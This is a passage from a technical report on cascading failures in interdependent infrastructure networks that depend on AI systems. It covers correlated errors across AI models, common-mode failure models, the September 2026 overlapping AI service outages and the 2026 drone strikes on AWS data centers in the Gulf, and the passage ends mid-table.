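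The time available to respond depends on how long each round lasts, which the theory doesn't include. If each round had to wait 15 minutes for batteries to drain, a plateau of 50 rounds would last more than 12 hours. If automated systems passed failures on within a second, it would last less than a minute. Grace periods therefore prevent some failures and slow the rest.

The plateau is long only when a system is just past the threshold. In *The microscopic origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems*, Gross, Volotsenko and colleagues (2024) found that the plateau's duration in coupled superconductors is inversely proportional to the square root of the distance past the threshold, as theory predicts for abstract networks. Four times the distance therefore halves the warning time. A disaster that pushes a system far past the threshold leaves almost no time to respond during the slow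 stage.

Where operators would have to look for warning signs depends on geography. In *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions*, Xue, Gao and colleagues (2026) simulated a square grid of nodes whose dependency links have a maximum length r. For intermediate values of r, the slow stage takes place in one or a few areas about r across, while the rest of the grid stays largely intact. One of these areas then becomes a hole that spreads until the whole grid has failed. The duration of the slow stage grows as r^(2/3), while the speed of the hole's spread is proportional to r. On a sufficiently large grid, raising r from 50 to 400 steps would make the warning four times as long and the collapse that follows eight times as fast.

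In that model, the average number of new failures per failure stays below one during the slow stage, even when the system is about to collapse. An operator who watched only the national average would conclude that the cascade was dying out. The sign of danger is a local patch of unusually heavy losses that keeps getting thinner.

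## Theory and tests: identical AI systems that fail together

The thresholds so far give how much initial damage destroys a system, but not how likely that much damage is. Large losses are extremely rare when nodes fail independently, but copies of one AI model don't. An input that causes an error in one copy will probably cause errors in the others, and a faulty update reaches every copy that installs it. An expired security certificate, or a supplier's decision to withdraw the model, would also stop all the copies at once.

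### How a shared model changes the odds

Suppose the AI layer in the five-network case consists of 10,000 instances (running copies of AI models), and each has a 5% chance of failing on a given day. With full coupling and k = 5, the system collapses when the layer loses about 24% of its nodes, or 2,400 instances. If the instances fail independently, about 500 fail per day, and the number is rarely below 430 or above 570. The chance of losing 2,400 in a day is below 1 in 10⁸⁰⁰.

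Now suppose that 3,000 of the instances run the same model. They never fail individually, but each day all 3,000 fail together with probability c. If c is 0.1%, average damage falls from 5% to about 3.5%, because these instances fail less often than the rest. But the chance of collapse rises from practically zero to 0.1% per day, or 31% over a year. The daily chance of collapse is at least c, however reliable the other 7,000 instances are.

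The network equations still apply. If the copies are scattered at random through the layer, losing all of them has the same effect as losing any other random 30% of the layer. The shared model only makes a large loss more likely. Copies may also share a location, which the next section covers.

The failure of a shared model could be fatal even if the model runs less than 24% of the layer's instances. If 5% of the other instances are down when it fails, a share of about 20% is enough. With ten equally common models, each with the same c of 0.1%, two would have to fail on the same day. If different models fail independently, the chance of that is about 0.0045%.

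Different models can also share an update channel, so one bad update can disable them all, as the CrowdStrike update of 2024 did to computers in many industries. A supplier can limit the damage by sending each update to a few percent of instances first. If a fault appears immediately, the supplier can stop the rollout well short of the threshold. A staged rollout doesn't help with a fault that stays hidden until a certain date or a rare input triggers it.

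### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers developed the beta-factor model in the 1970s, for nuclear power plants, to handle common-mode failures. It divides a component's failure probability Q into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable every component in the group, and the rest comes from causes that strike each component separately. The chance that all n components fail is then approximately

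βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ

With Q = 5% and β = 10%, two redundant components both fail 0.70% of the time, and three all fail 0.51% of the time. If the components failed independently, the figures would be 0.25% and 0.0125%. Adding more spares cannot bring the chance that all fail below βQ, which is 0.5% here.

If all 10,000 instances form one such group, average damage is still 5%, but the chance of collapse is 0.5%. The model is crude because a shared cause disables either a whole group or none of it, though later versions allow partial failures. Engineers usually estimate β from failure records for similar equipment, but no such records exist for an AI control layer.

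### Color-avoiding percolation

The beta-factor model has no connectivity links, so it can't show whether the surviving nodes can still reach one another. *Optimal redundancy against disjoint vulnerabilities in networks* (Krause, Danziger and Zlatić, 2015, the preprint of their 2016 paper) addresses this by giving every node one color. A color stands for a shared weakness, such as an owner, a location or, in an AI layer, a model. Two nodes are color-avoiding connected if, for every color, some path between them avoids all nodes of that color. The same path may avoid several colors, and the colors of the two end nodes don't count.

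To find the largest group of nodes connected in this way, Krause and colleagues delete one color at a time and identify the largest remaining component. A node belongs to the group if, for every deleted color, it is in that component or links to it.

With C equally common colors, deleting one color leaves (C − 1)/C of the nodes. The remaining network must have an average degree above 1, so the critical degree is C/(C − 1). The last column below uses their formula for the size of the group, with k = 5.

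| Equally common colors | Critical degree | Share of nodes in the color-avoiding group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 80% |
| 3 | 1.50 | 89% |
| 10 | 1.11 | 95% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 96% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few colors. The ordinary giant component holds 99% of the nodes. The group is smaller than that even with unlimited colors, because a node with only one link can't avoid its neighbor's color. Networks with a few highly connected hubs do worse than random networks of the same average degree, despite their resistance to random failures. The follow-up *Color-avoiding percolation* (2016) adds that making the dominant color less common improves connectivity.

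Krause and colleagues also colored a 2013 map of the Internet by country. They found that networks in less well-connected countries were more likely to be able to avoid any single country than networks in the United States were. A likely reason is that many American networks connect to the rest of the world only through other American networks.

Results for a single network are too optimistic for five coupled networks. A standalone AI layer with k = 5 keeps a giant component after losing one of two equally common models, but with full coupling the same loss destroys all five networks. Even four equally common models are too few, since losing one removes 25% of the layer. Five are enough if no other instances are down, and six are needed if 5% of the others are. At q = 0.5, where the AI layer can lose 75% of its nodes, two models would be enough.

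### Independently written programs

These counts assume that only one model fails at a time. Software engineers tested a similar assumption long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. The approach works best if the versions fail on different inputs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two American universities separately write 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar reflections show a threat and whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 test cases, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared each version's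 241 outputs per input with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. But failures coincided far more often than they would have if the programs had failed independently, and on some inputs eight programs failed together.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the Knight and Leveson experiment used a casual development process, student programmers and too small an acceptance test. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. They also pointed to a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities,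 which used a process close to the one the critics recommended. Its results also led to rejection of the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Voting among different versions still made the system much more reliable. A single version failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a group of three on about 40. If failures had been independent, a group of three would have failed on roughly 1.5, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 25.

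In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance test. In a million trials, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs made the same geometry mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Of the 158 pairs from different coding tools in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

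Groups of three averaged 131 failures per million, compared with 387 for single programs. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence that the technique is useful. But much of the gain comes from outvoting one poor program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, a calculation from the published totals gives an average of 173 failures for single programs and between 112 and 140 for groups of three.

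### Errors in language models

Several studies have since measured shared errors in AI models directly, and the evidence is clear for copies of a single model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested teams of 30 agents on estimation questions, using up to 15 small models. Combining a team's answers reduced the error by only 1–2% for the typical model, while unbiased and independent answers would have reduced it by 57–85%. The random differences between teammates canceled out, but the error they all made on a given question remained.

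Using different models helps, but less than it would if their failures were independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have brought. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of that gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so one model run under several sets of instructions shouldn't count as several separate supports.

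Failures were significantly correlated in 72% of program pairs on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, compared with 66% on ordinary inputs. If control systems behave similarly, backup models would be least independent in the unusual conditions of an emergency.

As models become more accurate, their errors may become more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong on a multiple-choice question gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Errors were more similar among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate models also make fewer errors, so joint failures could become rarer even as the remaining errors become more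 alike.

The usual statistic, the correlation between pairs of models, can miss the events that matter most to an AI layer. Imagine three models that are each wrong on half of all questions, with every pair overlapping exactly as often as chance predicts. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or never. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind in 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of 330 math problems, whereas a standard model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Chen attributes the excess to a "common-mode atom", a block of questions on which every model fails. (Chen also uses the symbol β, but for the rate at which all models fail, not for the beta factor.)

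Two other studies show how much the results depend on the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. At that level, averaging the three forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15%, compared with 67% for independent forecasts. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, although a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. A modeler therefore can't use a single correlation between two suppliers for every purpose.

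Some of the measured correlation may not come from the models. If the answer key is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to fail. Chen's 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so a few such mistakes would change it a lot. Comparing models with random guessing, as Kim and colleagues do, can also exaggerate the correlation, because test writers often include one wrong answer that is more tempting than the others. When an unlikely event happens, even forecasters who never shared information all err in the same direction.

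### From test errors to operational failures

None of these studies compares errors on tests with failures in service. The link is doubtful because most of the tests measure wrong answers, while the network models treat a failure as a node that stops working and is removed. Ron and colleagues say their experiment doesn't cover runtime failures such as network outages. The similarity of two models' errors may not predict whether they stop together, since models with very different errors could run in the same building and lose power at the same time.

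Shared test errors matter more when AI systems act on their answers. If several grid operators' systems misread the same unusual weather pattern, they could all schedule too little generation. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates how often two models are both wrong from how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Whether anyone noticed the scheduling error would depend partly on the second rate, because an operator who compares two models can detect a disagreement but not a mistake they share.

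The programming experiments give a rough β for wrong outputs, but using it for outages would be a guess. The failure rate of three voting versions divided by that of a single version is about 6% for Knight and Leveson's programs and 34% for the AI-written ones.

Measuring a shared model's chance of total failure directly would be slow. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 0.1% per day, a supplier would need about 3,000 days, or just over eight years, without a total failure, and would have replaced the model many times by then. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments can't justify assuming failures are independent at the extremely high reliability that life-critical systems need.

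### The outages of September 3, 2026

Real services can also go down together for reasons unrelated to how alike their models are. On the morning of September 3, 2026, in the United States, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had problems. Individual outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to fail at once.

The times below are in UTC, seven hours ahead of Pacific time. The start times for Claude and Grok come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. The other details come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), which includes later statements by the companies.

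| Services affected | Start | End | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's website and programming interface, Claude Code and Claude Cowork | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok on the web, mobile, X and its programming interface | 13:30 | About 17:00 for the slowest to recover | An outage at a computing center in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | About 14:43 | Fix at about 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error |

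Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Schoon (2026) noted in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* that Google never reported an outage. CircleID found no sign of a major incident at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Cloudflare, which many online services rely on.

A shared supplier is a plausible explanation for why Claude and Grok failed together. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, apologized to its "impacted compute partners" for the Memphis outage, and Anthropic, which develops Claude, is known to rent computing from the same group. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) puts the rent for the Colossus 1 data center at $1.25 billion a month. The two services also began to fail within about seven minutes of each other.

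Still, neither company has confirmed the connection. SpaceXAI didn't name the partners, and Anthropic didn't name the infrastructure. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, wrote in *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026) that Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1 and that SpaceX's other two data centers are more than 10 miles away. If that was still the arrangement in September, Grok presumably ran at another site, and a shared fault would have had to affect more than one site.

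Traffic displaced from the other two services could explain ChatGPT's errors, which began more than an hour after those services failed. That delay would have given users time to switch. If the extra traffic caused the errors, this was propagation rather than a common-mode failure. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, attributed the first round of errors to routing and didn't mention extra demand, but a surge in traffic could have exposed a routing fault that was harmless at normal volumes.

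Coincidence is also possible, and its likelihood depends heavily on how often each service fails. If each had 20 independent three-hour outages a year, all three would overlap about once in 350 years; with 60 each, about once in 13 years. Outages that cluster during working hours, when demand is high and engineers make changes, would coincide more often. Xinhua reported that no public information confirmed a common cause, so any of these explanations, or more than one, may be right.

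An operator that used the three services as backups for one another would have had all three impaired at once for at least 34 minutes, whatever the cause. Many requests still succeeded because some of the failures were partial. The best protection depends on the cause. If a shared supplier failed, the operator would need a backup that runs in another supplier's data center. If traffic displaced from one service overloaded the others, it would need capacity reserved in advance. A fallback that doesn't use AI would help in either case, and also if the timing was a coincidence.

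## Theory and maps: the geographic clustering of data centers

AI systems from different companies can fail together because they are in the same place. A flood or fire damages whatever is nearby. Infrastructure also connects mostly to its neighbors; a power line, for example, usually runs to the next substation. The random networks in the earlier sections have no distances, so physicists have repeated the calculations for networks laid out on maps, where short links protect some systems and endanger others.

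### Dependency length

The simplest map is a square lattice, a grid in which each node has connectivity links to its four nearest neighbors. In *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks*, Li, Bashan and colleagues (2012) laid one lattice over another and paired each node with a node in the other, at most r steps away in each direction. The limit r is the dependency length. One step is the distance between neighboring nodes, so if substations stood 10 km apart, r = 8 would allow a dependency to reach 80 km east or west and 80 km north or south.

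They removed random nodes from one lattice and followed the cascade.

| Dependency length r | Threshold p_c | Fatal loss in the damaged lattice | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.593 | 41% | Continuous |
| About 8 | 0.738 | 26% | Changes from continuous to abrupt |
| Unlimited | 0.683 | 32% | Abrupt |

At r = 0, each node's partner is at the same spot, so both lattices lose the same nodes and the pair behaves like a single lattice. When r is unlimited, partners are random, as in the earlier sections. The pair is most fragile at intermediate values of r.

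A node right at the edge of a failed area has a one-half chance of having lost its partner, because half of the area within its reach is gone, while a node r steps away has lost nothing. A lattice needs about 59% of its nodes to hold together, so the strip closest to the edge is too sparse to do so. Whether it breaks up depends on its width, since fragments need room to come loose. In an otherwise undamaged lattice, the strip where fewer than 59% of nodes survive is about 0.19r wide. Li and colleagues estimate that it must be 7.6 nodes wide to break away, which requires r = 41, and their simulations put the threshold at about 38. Above that length, a straight edge advances through a lattice that has no other damage. If random damage has already thinned the lattice, the edge can advance at a shorter r.

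This also explains the change at r ≈ 8. When r is small, random damage opens many holes wider than r before any edge can advance. Once edges start to advance, they do so from many holes and can stop at any stage, so the collapse is continuous. When r is larger, the lattice reaches the point at which an edge could advance before it has a hole big enough to start the advance. It stays almost whole until chance produces a hole about r across, which can take the removal of just one more node, and then the whole lattice collapses. A larger map has more places where such a hole could form, so the threshold tends to rise with system size.

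Short distances protect less against abrupt collapse when more networks depend on each other. In simulations by Shekhtman and colleagues, the critical length at which collapse becomes abrupt falls from about 8 steps for two fully dependent lattices to 1 step for 11 lattices in a tree. The critical length for five networks is somewhere in between. Weaker coupling raises it.

Loops of dependence can make a system collapse even when links are short. Three lattices that each depend strongly on the other two, for example, collapse even at r = 1. The previous results for matching nodes showed that a ring does no extra harm when every chain of dependence returns to its starting point. At r = 1, however, a chain can lead to the substation next door instead of the original one, and so move from site to site, one step at a time. Shekhtman and colleagues also calculated the strongest coupling at which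 a system with loops can work. Short links raise that limit when each network depends on only a few others, but with about 15 or more, r = 1 is hardly better than unlimited r. An AI layer with four partners is well below that number, so local dependencies would still help it somewhat.

### Weak coupling between lattices

Bashan and colleagues found that, with unlimited dependency links, any coupling between two lattices, however weak, makes the collapse abrupt. But two random networks with k = 4 collapse abruptly only when q is above 0.5.

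The difference comes from how a single network behaves just above its own threshold. As before, g(x) is the share of the remaining nodes that are still connected when a fraction x remains. When the same damage hits both networks, the collapse is continuous only if the losses they pass back and forth keep shrinking from round to round, all the way down to the threshold. This requires

p² q g′(p_c) ≤ 1

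Here p_c is the threshold of a single network and g′ is the slope of g. In a random network, the slope at the threshold is 2k, so a small enough q satisfies the condition. In a two-dimensional lattice, g rises from the threshold as (x − p_c)^(5/36), so its slope there is infinite and no q above zero satisfies the condition.

The jump is also large. At q = 0.5, coupled lattices collapse when about half of each network still works, while random networks with k = 4 have shrunk to nothing by the time they collapse. In a new calculation from the same equations, more than 40% of each lattice still works just before collapse, even at q = 0.2. An operator of weakly coupled spatial networks would therefore see less decline before a collapse.

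The phrase "extreme vulnerability" in the paper's title fits this suddenness better than the thresholds. According to the equations of Shekhtman and colleagues, when five fully coupled lattices form a star, losing about 25% of the central lattice is fatal. For random networks with the same average degree, k = 4, the figure was 4.4%. The lattices withstand a larger loss because every node starts with four links.

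Real grids are closer to lattices than to random networks in how much dependence on an AI layer they can survive. If the layer fails completely, an outer random network with k = 5 survives as long as q, the fraction of its nodes that depend on the layer, is below 0.8. A lattice needs 59% of its nodes, so it fails once q passes 0.41. Bashan and colleagues found that the outer lattices in a star can outlast the center if there are enough of them, because a center with many dependencies collapses early, when the outer lattices have lost relatively little.

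### Damage in one place

Random failures model earthquakes poorly. In *Spatially localized attacks on interdependent networks*, Berezin, Bashan and colleagues (2013) instead removed every node within a circular area of one of two fully dependent lattices. They first lowered the lattices' average degree because studies of real power grids had found about three links per node.

The average degree and r determine which of three ranges the lattices are in. In the stable range, a hole of any finite size stays where it is. In the unstable range, the lattices collapse even without a hole. The metastable range lies between these two. There, a hole below a critical radius barely grows, while a larger one spreads until nothing is left. Berezin and colleagues compare this to supercooled water, which stays liquid below its freezing point until a disturbance makes it freeze.

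The hole spreads by the same process as the straight edge. Nodes just outside it lose partners, and the thinned ring breaks into fragments, which enlarges the hole. A small hole removes fewer of the partners of nodes near its edge, and the thinned ring may be too narrow to break up. Whether the hole spreads depends only on the area within a distance r of it, so the size of the rest of the map doesn't matter. If the critical radius is 20 steps, for example, a hole of about 1,260 nodes causes complete collapse in both a lattice of 250,000 nodes, where it is 0.5% of the total, and one of 25 million, where it is 0.005%. Random damage causes collapse only when it removes a fixed share of all nodes, so a larger map needs more failures.

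The critical hole is smallest when r is just long enough for the system to be metastable. Longer links spread the same damage over a wider ring, so the ring loses a smaller share of its nodes. The weakness disappears when r is unlimited, because the partners of the lost nodes are scattered across the entire map. It also disappears at r = 0, because the damage in the second lattice stays in place.

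Later models show that features other than dependency links can also produce this effect. In *Spreading of localized attacks in spatial multiplex networks* (2017), the connectivity links have a characteristic length, and holes above a critical radius again destroy the system. *Nucleation phenomena and extreme vulnerability of spatial k-core systems* (2023) finds a critical radius that doesn't depend on system size in a model where a node fails when too few of its neighbors work. Clustered damage can be worse than random damage even in models without distances, as Dong, Hao and colleagues (2016) found for stars of clustered networks in *Localized attack on clustering networks*.

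A map of cities, each with dense links inside and fewer links outside, is closer to real geography. *Spreading of localized attacks on spatial multiplex networks with a community structure* (2019) compares such maps at the same total number of links per node. In the metastable range, a narrow range just above the critical degree of 2.4554, communities with more links to one another are more vulnerable to a local hole than self-sufficient ones, because they have fewer links inside.

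The hole in the model of Berezin and colleagues keeps growing only because each network depends on the other. These results are therefore not a forecast that one destroyed substation could black out a continent.

### Why a distant data center acts like a long link

A data center draws its power from nearby but can serve customers anywhere. In a spatial model, it therefore has a short dependency link to its power supply and can have very long ones to its customers.

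In simulations by Shekhtman and colleagues, results at r = 30 already begin to match those for unlimited r. If substations are 10 km apart, 30 steps is 300 km. The theory for unlimited links therefore better describes a data center that serves a whole large country, at least on the customers' side.

A local disaster then works differently. The loss of a cluster of data centers leaves a hole in the AI layer, but the customers who lose service are scattered, so no ring of thinned nodes forms around anything. The cluster's share of the layer now decides the outcome. A new calculation for lattices with full coupling and unlimited links gives these fatal losses:

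| System | Random loss in the AI layer | Loss of one compact area of the AI layer |
|---|---|---|
| AI layer and one other network | 32% | 40% |
| AI layer and four others | 25% | 27% |

Losing a compact area is slightly less harmful than losing the same number of scattered sites, because the rest of the AI layer starts out fully connected. With four outer networks, the difference almost vanishes. Losing a single cluster that held more than about 27% of the nodes could bring down all five networks.

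Northern Virginia is the obvious place to check because it has the world's largest concentration of data centers. The number to compare with 27% is the share of essential AI services that run there and have no working copy outside the area. The region's share of the world's servers or megawatts would be the wrong number, for the same reason that AI adoption is the wrong number for q. Much of that computing has nothing to do with infrastructure, and some of what does could run elsewhere. Treating every site as equal, as a lattice does, would also be a mistake, since one large AI campus may run more of these essential services than dozens of small sites.

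Short supply links still matter inside a cluster because neighboring data centers may draw power from one substation or send traffic along one fiber route, so a single fault can stop several of them. Rinaldi and colleagues would call this geographic dependence. Short and long links can also combine to create feedback if a data center helps run a distant grid that powers another data center. None of the lattice models above mixes short and long links in this way.

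### Zones and regions

Cloud companies try to limit geographic dependence by dividing their sites into regions and availability zones. A region is a group of data centers in one part of the world. Its zones are separate sites, close enough to keep copies of data up to date but far enough apart that one accident shouldn't reach two. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that zones take over for one another after a localized failure such as a fire or a power outage, but customers are responsible for their own remote backups.

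This can work well when only one zone has problems. In May 2026, one zone of Amazon's US-EAST-1 region in Northern Virginia was impaired. MongoDB's *AWS Availability Zone use1-az4 in US-EAST-1 Region is Impaired* (2026) reports that the database company repaired affected nodes where it could, created new ones in the healthy zones, and closed the incident on May 9.

The arrangement assumes that the hole is smaller than the distance between zones. In March 2026 it wasn't.

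### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had three zones in its United Arab Emirates cloud region when the war with Iran began. Fortune (2026), citing the company's statement, reported that drones struck two AWS facilities there and that another came down near a site in Bahrain. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility.

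AWS's public status log (2026) gives most of the sequence of events for the Emirates. Pingoru, a company that tracks outages, preserved a copy of the early messages about Bahrain in *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1, about 12:30 | Objects strike a data center in the first Emirati zone and start a fire |
| March 2, 05:56 | AWS starts to investigate errors in one Bahraini zone |
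| March 2, 05:59 | AWS starts to investigate new errors in the Emirates, soon traced to a second zone |
| April 30 | AWS expects the restoration of the Emirati region to take several months |
| September 15 | AWS gives up on data held only in the first Emirati zone |

Backup power made no difference at the first site because the fire department shut off the generators as well as the grid supply while fighting the fire. A modeler who counted on 12 hours of generator fuel would have overestimated the site's backup time by 12 hours.

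The region nevertheless coped with the first loss. Applications that customers ran in several zones kept working, and so did S3, Amazon's main storage service, which AWS designed to survive the complete loss of one zone. But demand moved to the two healthy zones, where customers had to wait longer for new servers, and some functions for managing network addresses failed across the region.

The second loss was much worse. S3 began to reject a large share of requests to store or retrieve data. Nobody could start new servers anywhere in the region, including in the third zone, which was still physically undamaged. Other services failed because they relied on S3 or the database service DynamoDB. This was a cascade of sorts, but it spread through software inside one company. AWS worked on S3 and DynamoDB first so that the services that depended on them could recover.

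The two Emirati zones failed about 17 hours apart, according to the log, although TeleGeography describes the losses as simultaneous. Customers therefore had time to act, and AWS advised them during those hours to use the region's other zones or a different region. Those who stayed in the region and picked one of its two other zones at random had an even chance of moving into the one that failed next.

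Something similar happened more slowly in Bahrain. On March 2, the software company Kong was moving its services to the region's two healthy zones, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). Around March 23, a customer's report collected by IsDown (2026) described trouble in a second Bahraini zone. Haranas's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* also mentions renewed disruption from drone activity some weeks after the first strikes. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that by September, AWS had told customers that the damage in Bahrain covered several zones and exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand. AWS could not restore data that existed only in that region.

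AWS's estimate of the repair time grew from hours on March 1 to at least a day on March 2 and several months by the end of April. In September, AWS promised another update "in the coming months". The log still showed the Emirati region as disrupted after November 11, more than eight months after the first strike. The affected services included Bedrock, through which customers run AI models. The tracker Pingoru labels the Bahrain incident as resolved on April 21, after 50 days, but the region had not recovered, so a modeler who took repair times from such a site would have the wrong figure for Bahrain.

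### Whether the work could move

AWS says that most customers had re-established their operations in other regions by September, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. It gives no figure, and it has an interest in reporting that customers recovered. Customers' own records show that recovery depended on location. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* urged customers in the Emirates to move their databases to another region at once. Databases in Bahrain could not be moved, backed up or restored, and data stored only there could not be recovered.

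Moving also required tools that the strikes had disrupted. AWS's management console and command-line tools, which customers use to copy data and start replacement servers, partly failed when the second Emirati zone failed. This resembles the "catch 22" in Danziger and Barabási's repair model. It was less severe, though, because AWS had engineers and working regions elsewhere, and the console was running again, with some errors, by March 3.

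The largest omission in lattice models is rerouting. Each node in those models has one fixed partner, whereas a customer of an AI service may not notice which data center answers a request. Distant data centers therefore serve as backups, and the effect of losing a cluster depends on how much load the surviving sites can carry.

Capacity is the first limit. If three equal zones each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, the other two can take its work and run at 90%. If two fail, the last would have to run at 180%. To survive the loss of any two, each zone would have to leave two thirds of its capacity idle in normal times, which is expensive when AI hardware is in short supply. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is. The lattice models don't include load, so they can't show a healthy site failing from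 a sudden overload.

Data also limits whether a system can move to another region. A general-purpose model can answer from any site that holds a copy of it, but a system that controls a power grid also needs the grid's current measurements, its settings and permission to act. If those existed only in the lost region, spare computers elsewhere would be of little use. Distance also adds delay, and some countries require certain data to stay within their borders. AWS told customers to consider both when choosing a new region. A control system that must respond within a few milliseconds may have no acceptable site outside its own region, but a system that plans maintenance could run on another continent.

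The models also assume that damage begins in one network, but a missile, flood or earthquake can hit data centers, substations and exchanges in the same area at once, along with the roads that repair crews would use. Data networks also include long-distance cables, so the AI layer's connectivity links are less like a lattice than a power grid's links are. For dependencies that have to stay local, such as a data center's power supply, the spatial theory is still the best guide to how damage could spread. For services that can move, a modeler needs to know which regions hold working copies, how much spare capacity those regions have and how long it takes to switch to them.

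## Simulations of real power, communication and transport systems

In both the lattice models and the random networks, a power line works as long as the substations at both ends do. A real line also disconnects if the current through it stays too high. Engineers have long used computer models to calculate how currents shift when a line fails. Researchers can therefore use these models to check what percolation theory implies about a power grid.

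### Why a connected grid can still fail

Suppose a power plant sends 300 megawatts to a city over three identical lines, each with a limit of 140 megawatts. If one line fails, the other two carry 150 megawatts each, which is over the limit. When one of those disconnects, the last has to carry all 300 and disconnects as well. In a percolation model, the city would still be connected after one of the three lines was removed.

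Current also doesn't choose a single path. It uses every available route at once, and the usual approximation, called DC power flow, gives the flow between nodes i and j as

F = (θᵢ − θⱼ)/x

Here θ is the phase angle of the voltage at each node, and x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. A failure changes the angles across the connected grid, so the next line to overload may be far away. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) points out that many successive outages in the 1996 blackout in the western United States were hundreds of miles apart. In a percolation model, by contrast, damage moves only along links.

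Percolation can also exaggerate the damage, because fragments outside the giant component may still have power, and a grid that is short of power can disconnect some customers to keep supplying the rest. These errors run in opposite directions, so finding out which is larger requires running both kinds of model on the same grid.

### Connectivity and blackout size

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, modeled node failures in 40 areas of the grid in eastern North America, each with between 336 and 1,473 nodes. They removed up to ten nodes, at random or by targeting those with the most links, the most power flow or some other feature. For each removal they calculated the connectivity loss, which is the average share of power plants that a node can no longer reach. They then simulated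 the overloads that followed and measured how much demand went unserved.

Attacks on important nodes did more harm on average than random failures, whether harm was measured by connectivity loss or blackout size. But the two measures often gave different results in individual cases. Their correlation was 0.48 across all the simulations and only 0.21 for random failures, the kind that most percolation thresholds describe. Many disturbances with a connectivity loss below 10% caused very large blackouts. Connectivity loss roughly predicted the smallest blackout that could follow, but the actual blackout could be almost any size above that.

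The choice of measure also changed which nodes looked most important to protect. These were the nodes with the most links when damage was measured by connectivity loss, but the nodes that carried the most power when it was measured by blackout size. Removing ten of the nodes that carried the most power cut off 72% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten that carried the least. A 2009 paper by Wang and Rong had attracted government and press attention by arguing that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could cause disproportionately large failures. The 5% figure is evidence against that claim, although Wang and Rong defined load differently.

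The blackout sizes also came from a simulation rather than historical records, so the disagreement is between two models. The power-flow model is more credible for overloads because it includes the physics that causes them.

### Coupling a grid to its control system

Korkali and colleagues tested whether the main conclusion of the two-network theory, that coupling makes systems fragile, holds when the grid is modeled with realistic physics. They used a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links. They copied the grid's layout for the communications network, because utilities usually build control networks alongside power lines, and then randomly rewired 10% of the copy. The coupling strength q was the share of grid nodes linked to a communications node.

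The study compared a percolation model with three power-flow models. In the power-flow models, a control center gathers measurements every simulated minute, calculates the smallest cuts in supply and demand that would relieve the overloaded lines, and orders those cuts. The three models differ in how failures spread between the networks.

| Model | When a communications node fails | When a power node loses supply | Effect of raising q |
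|---|---|---|---|
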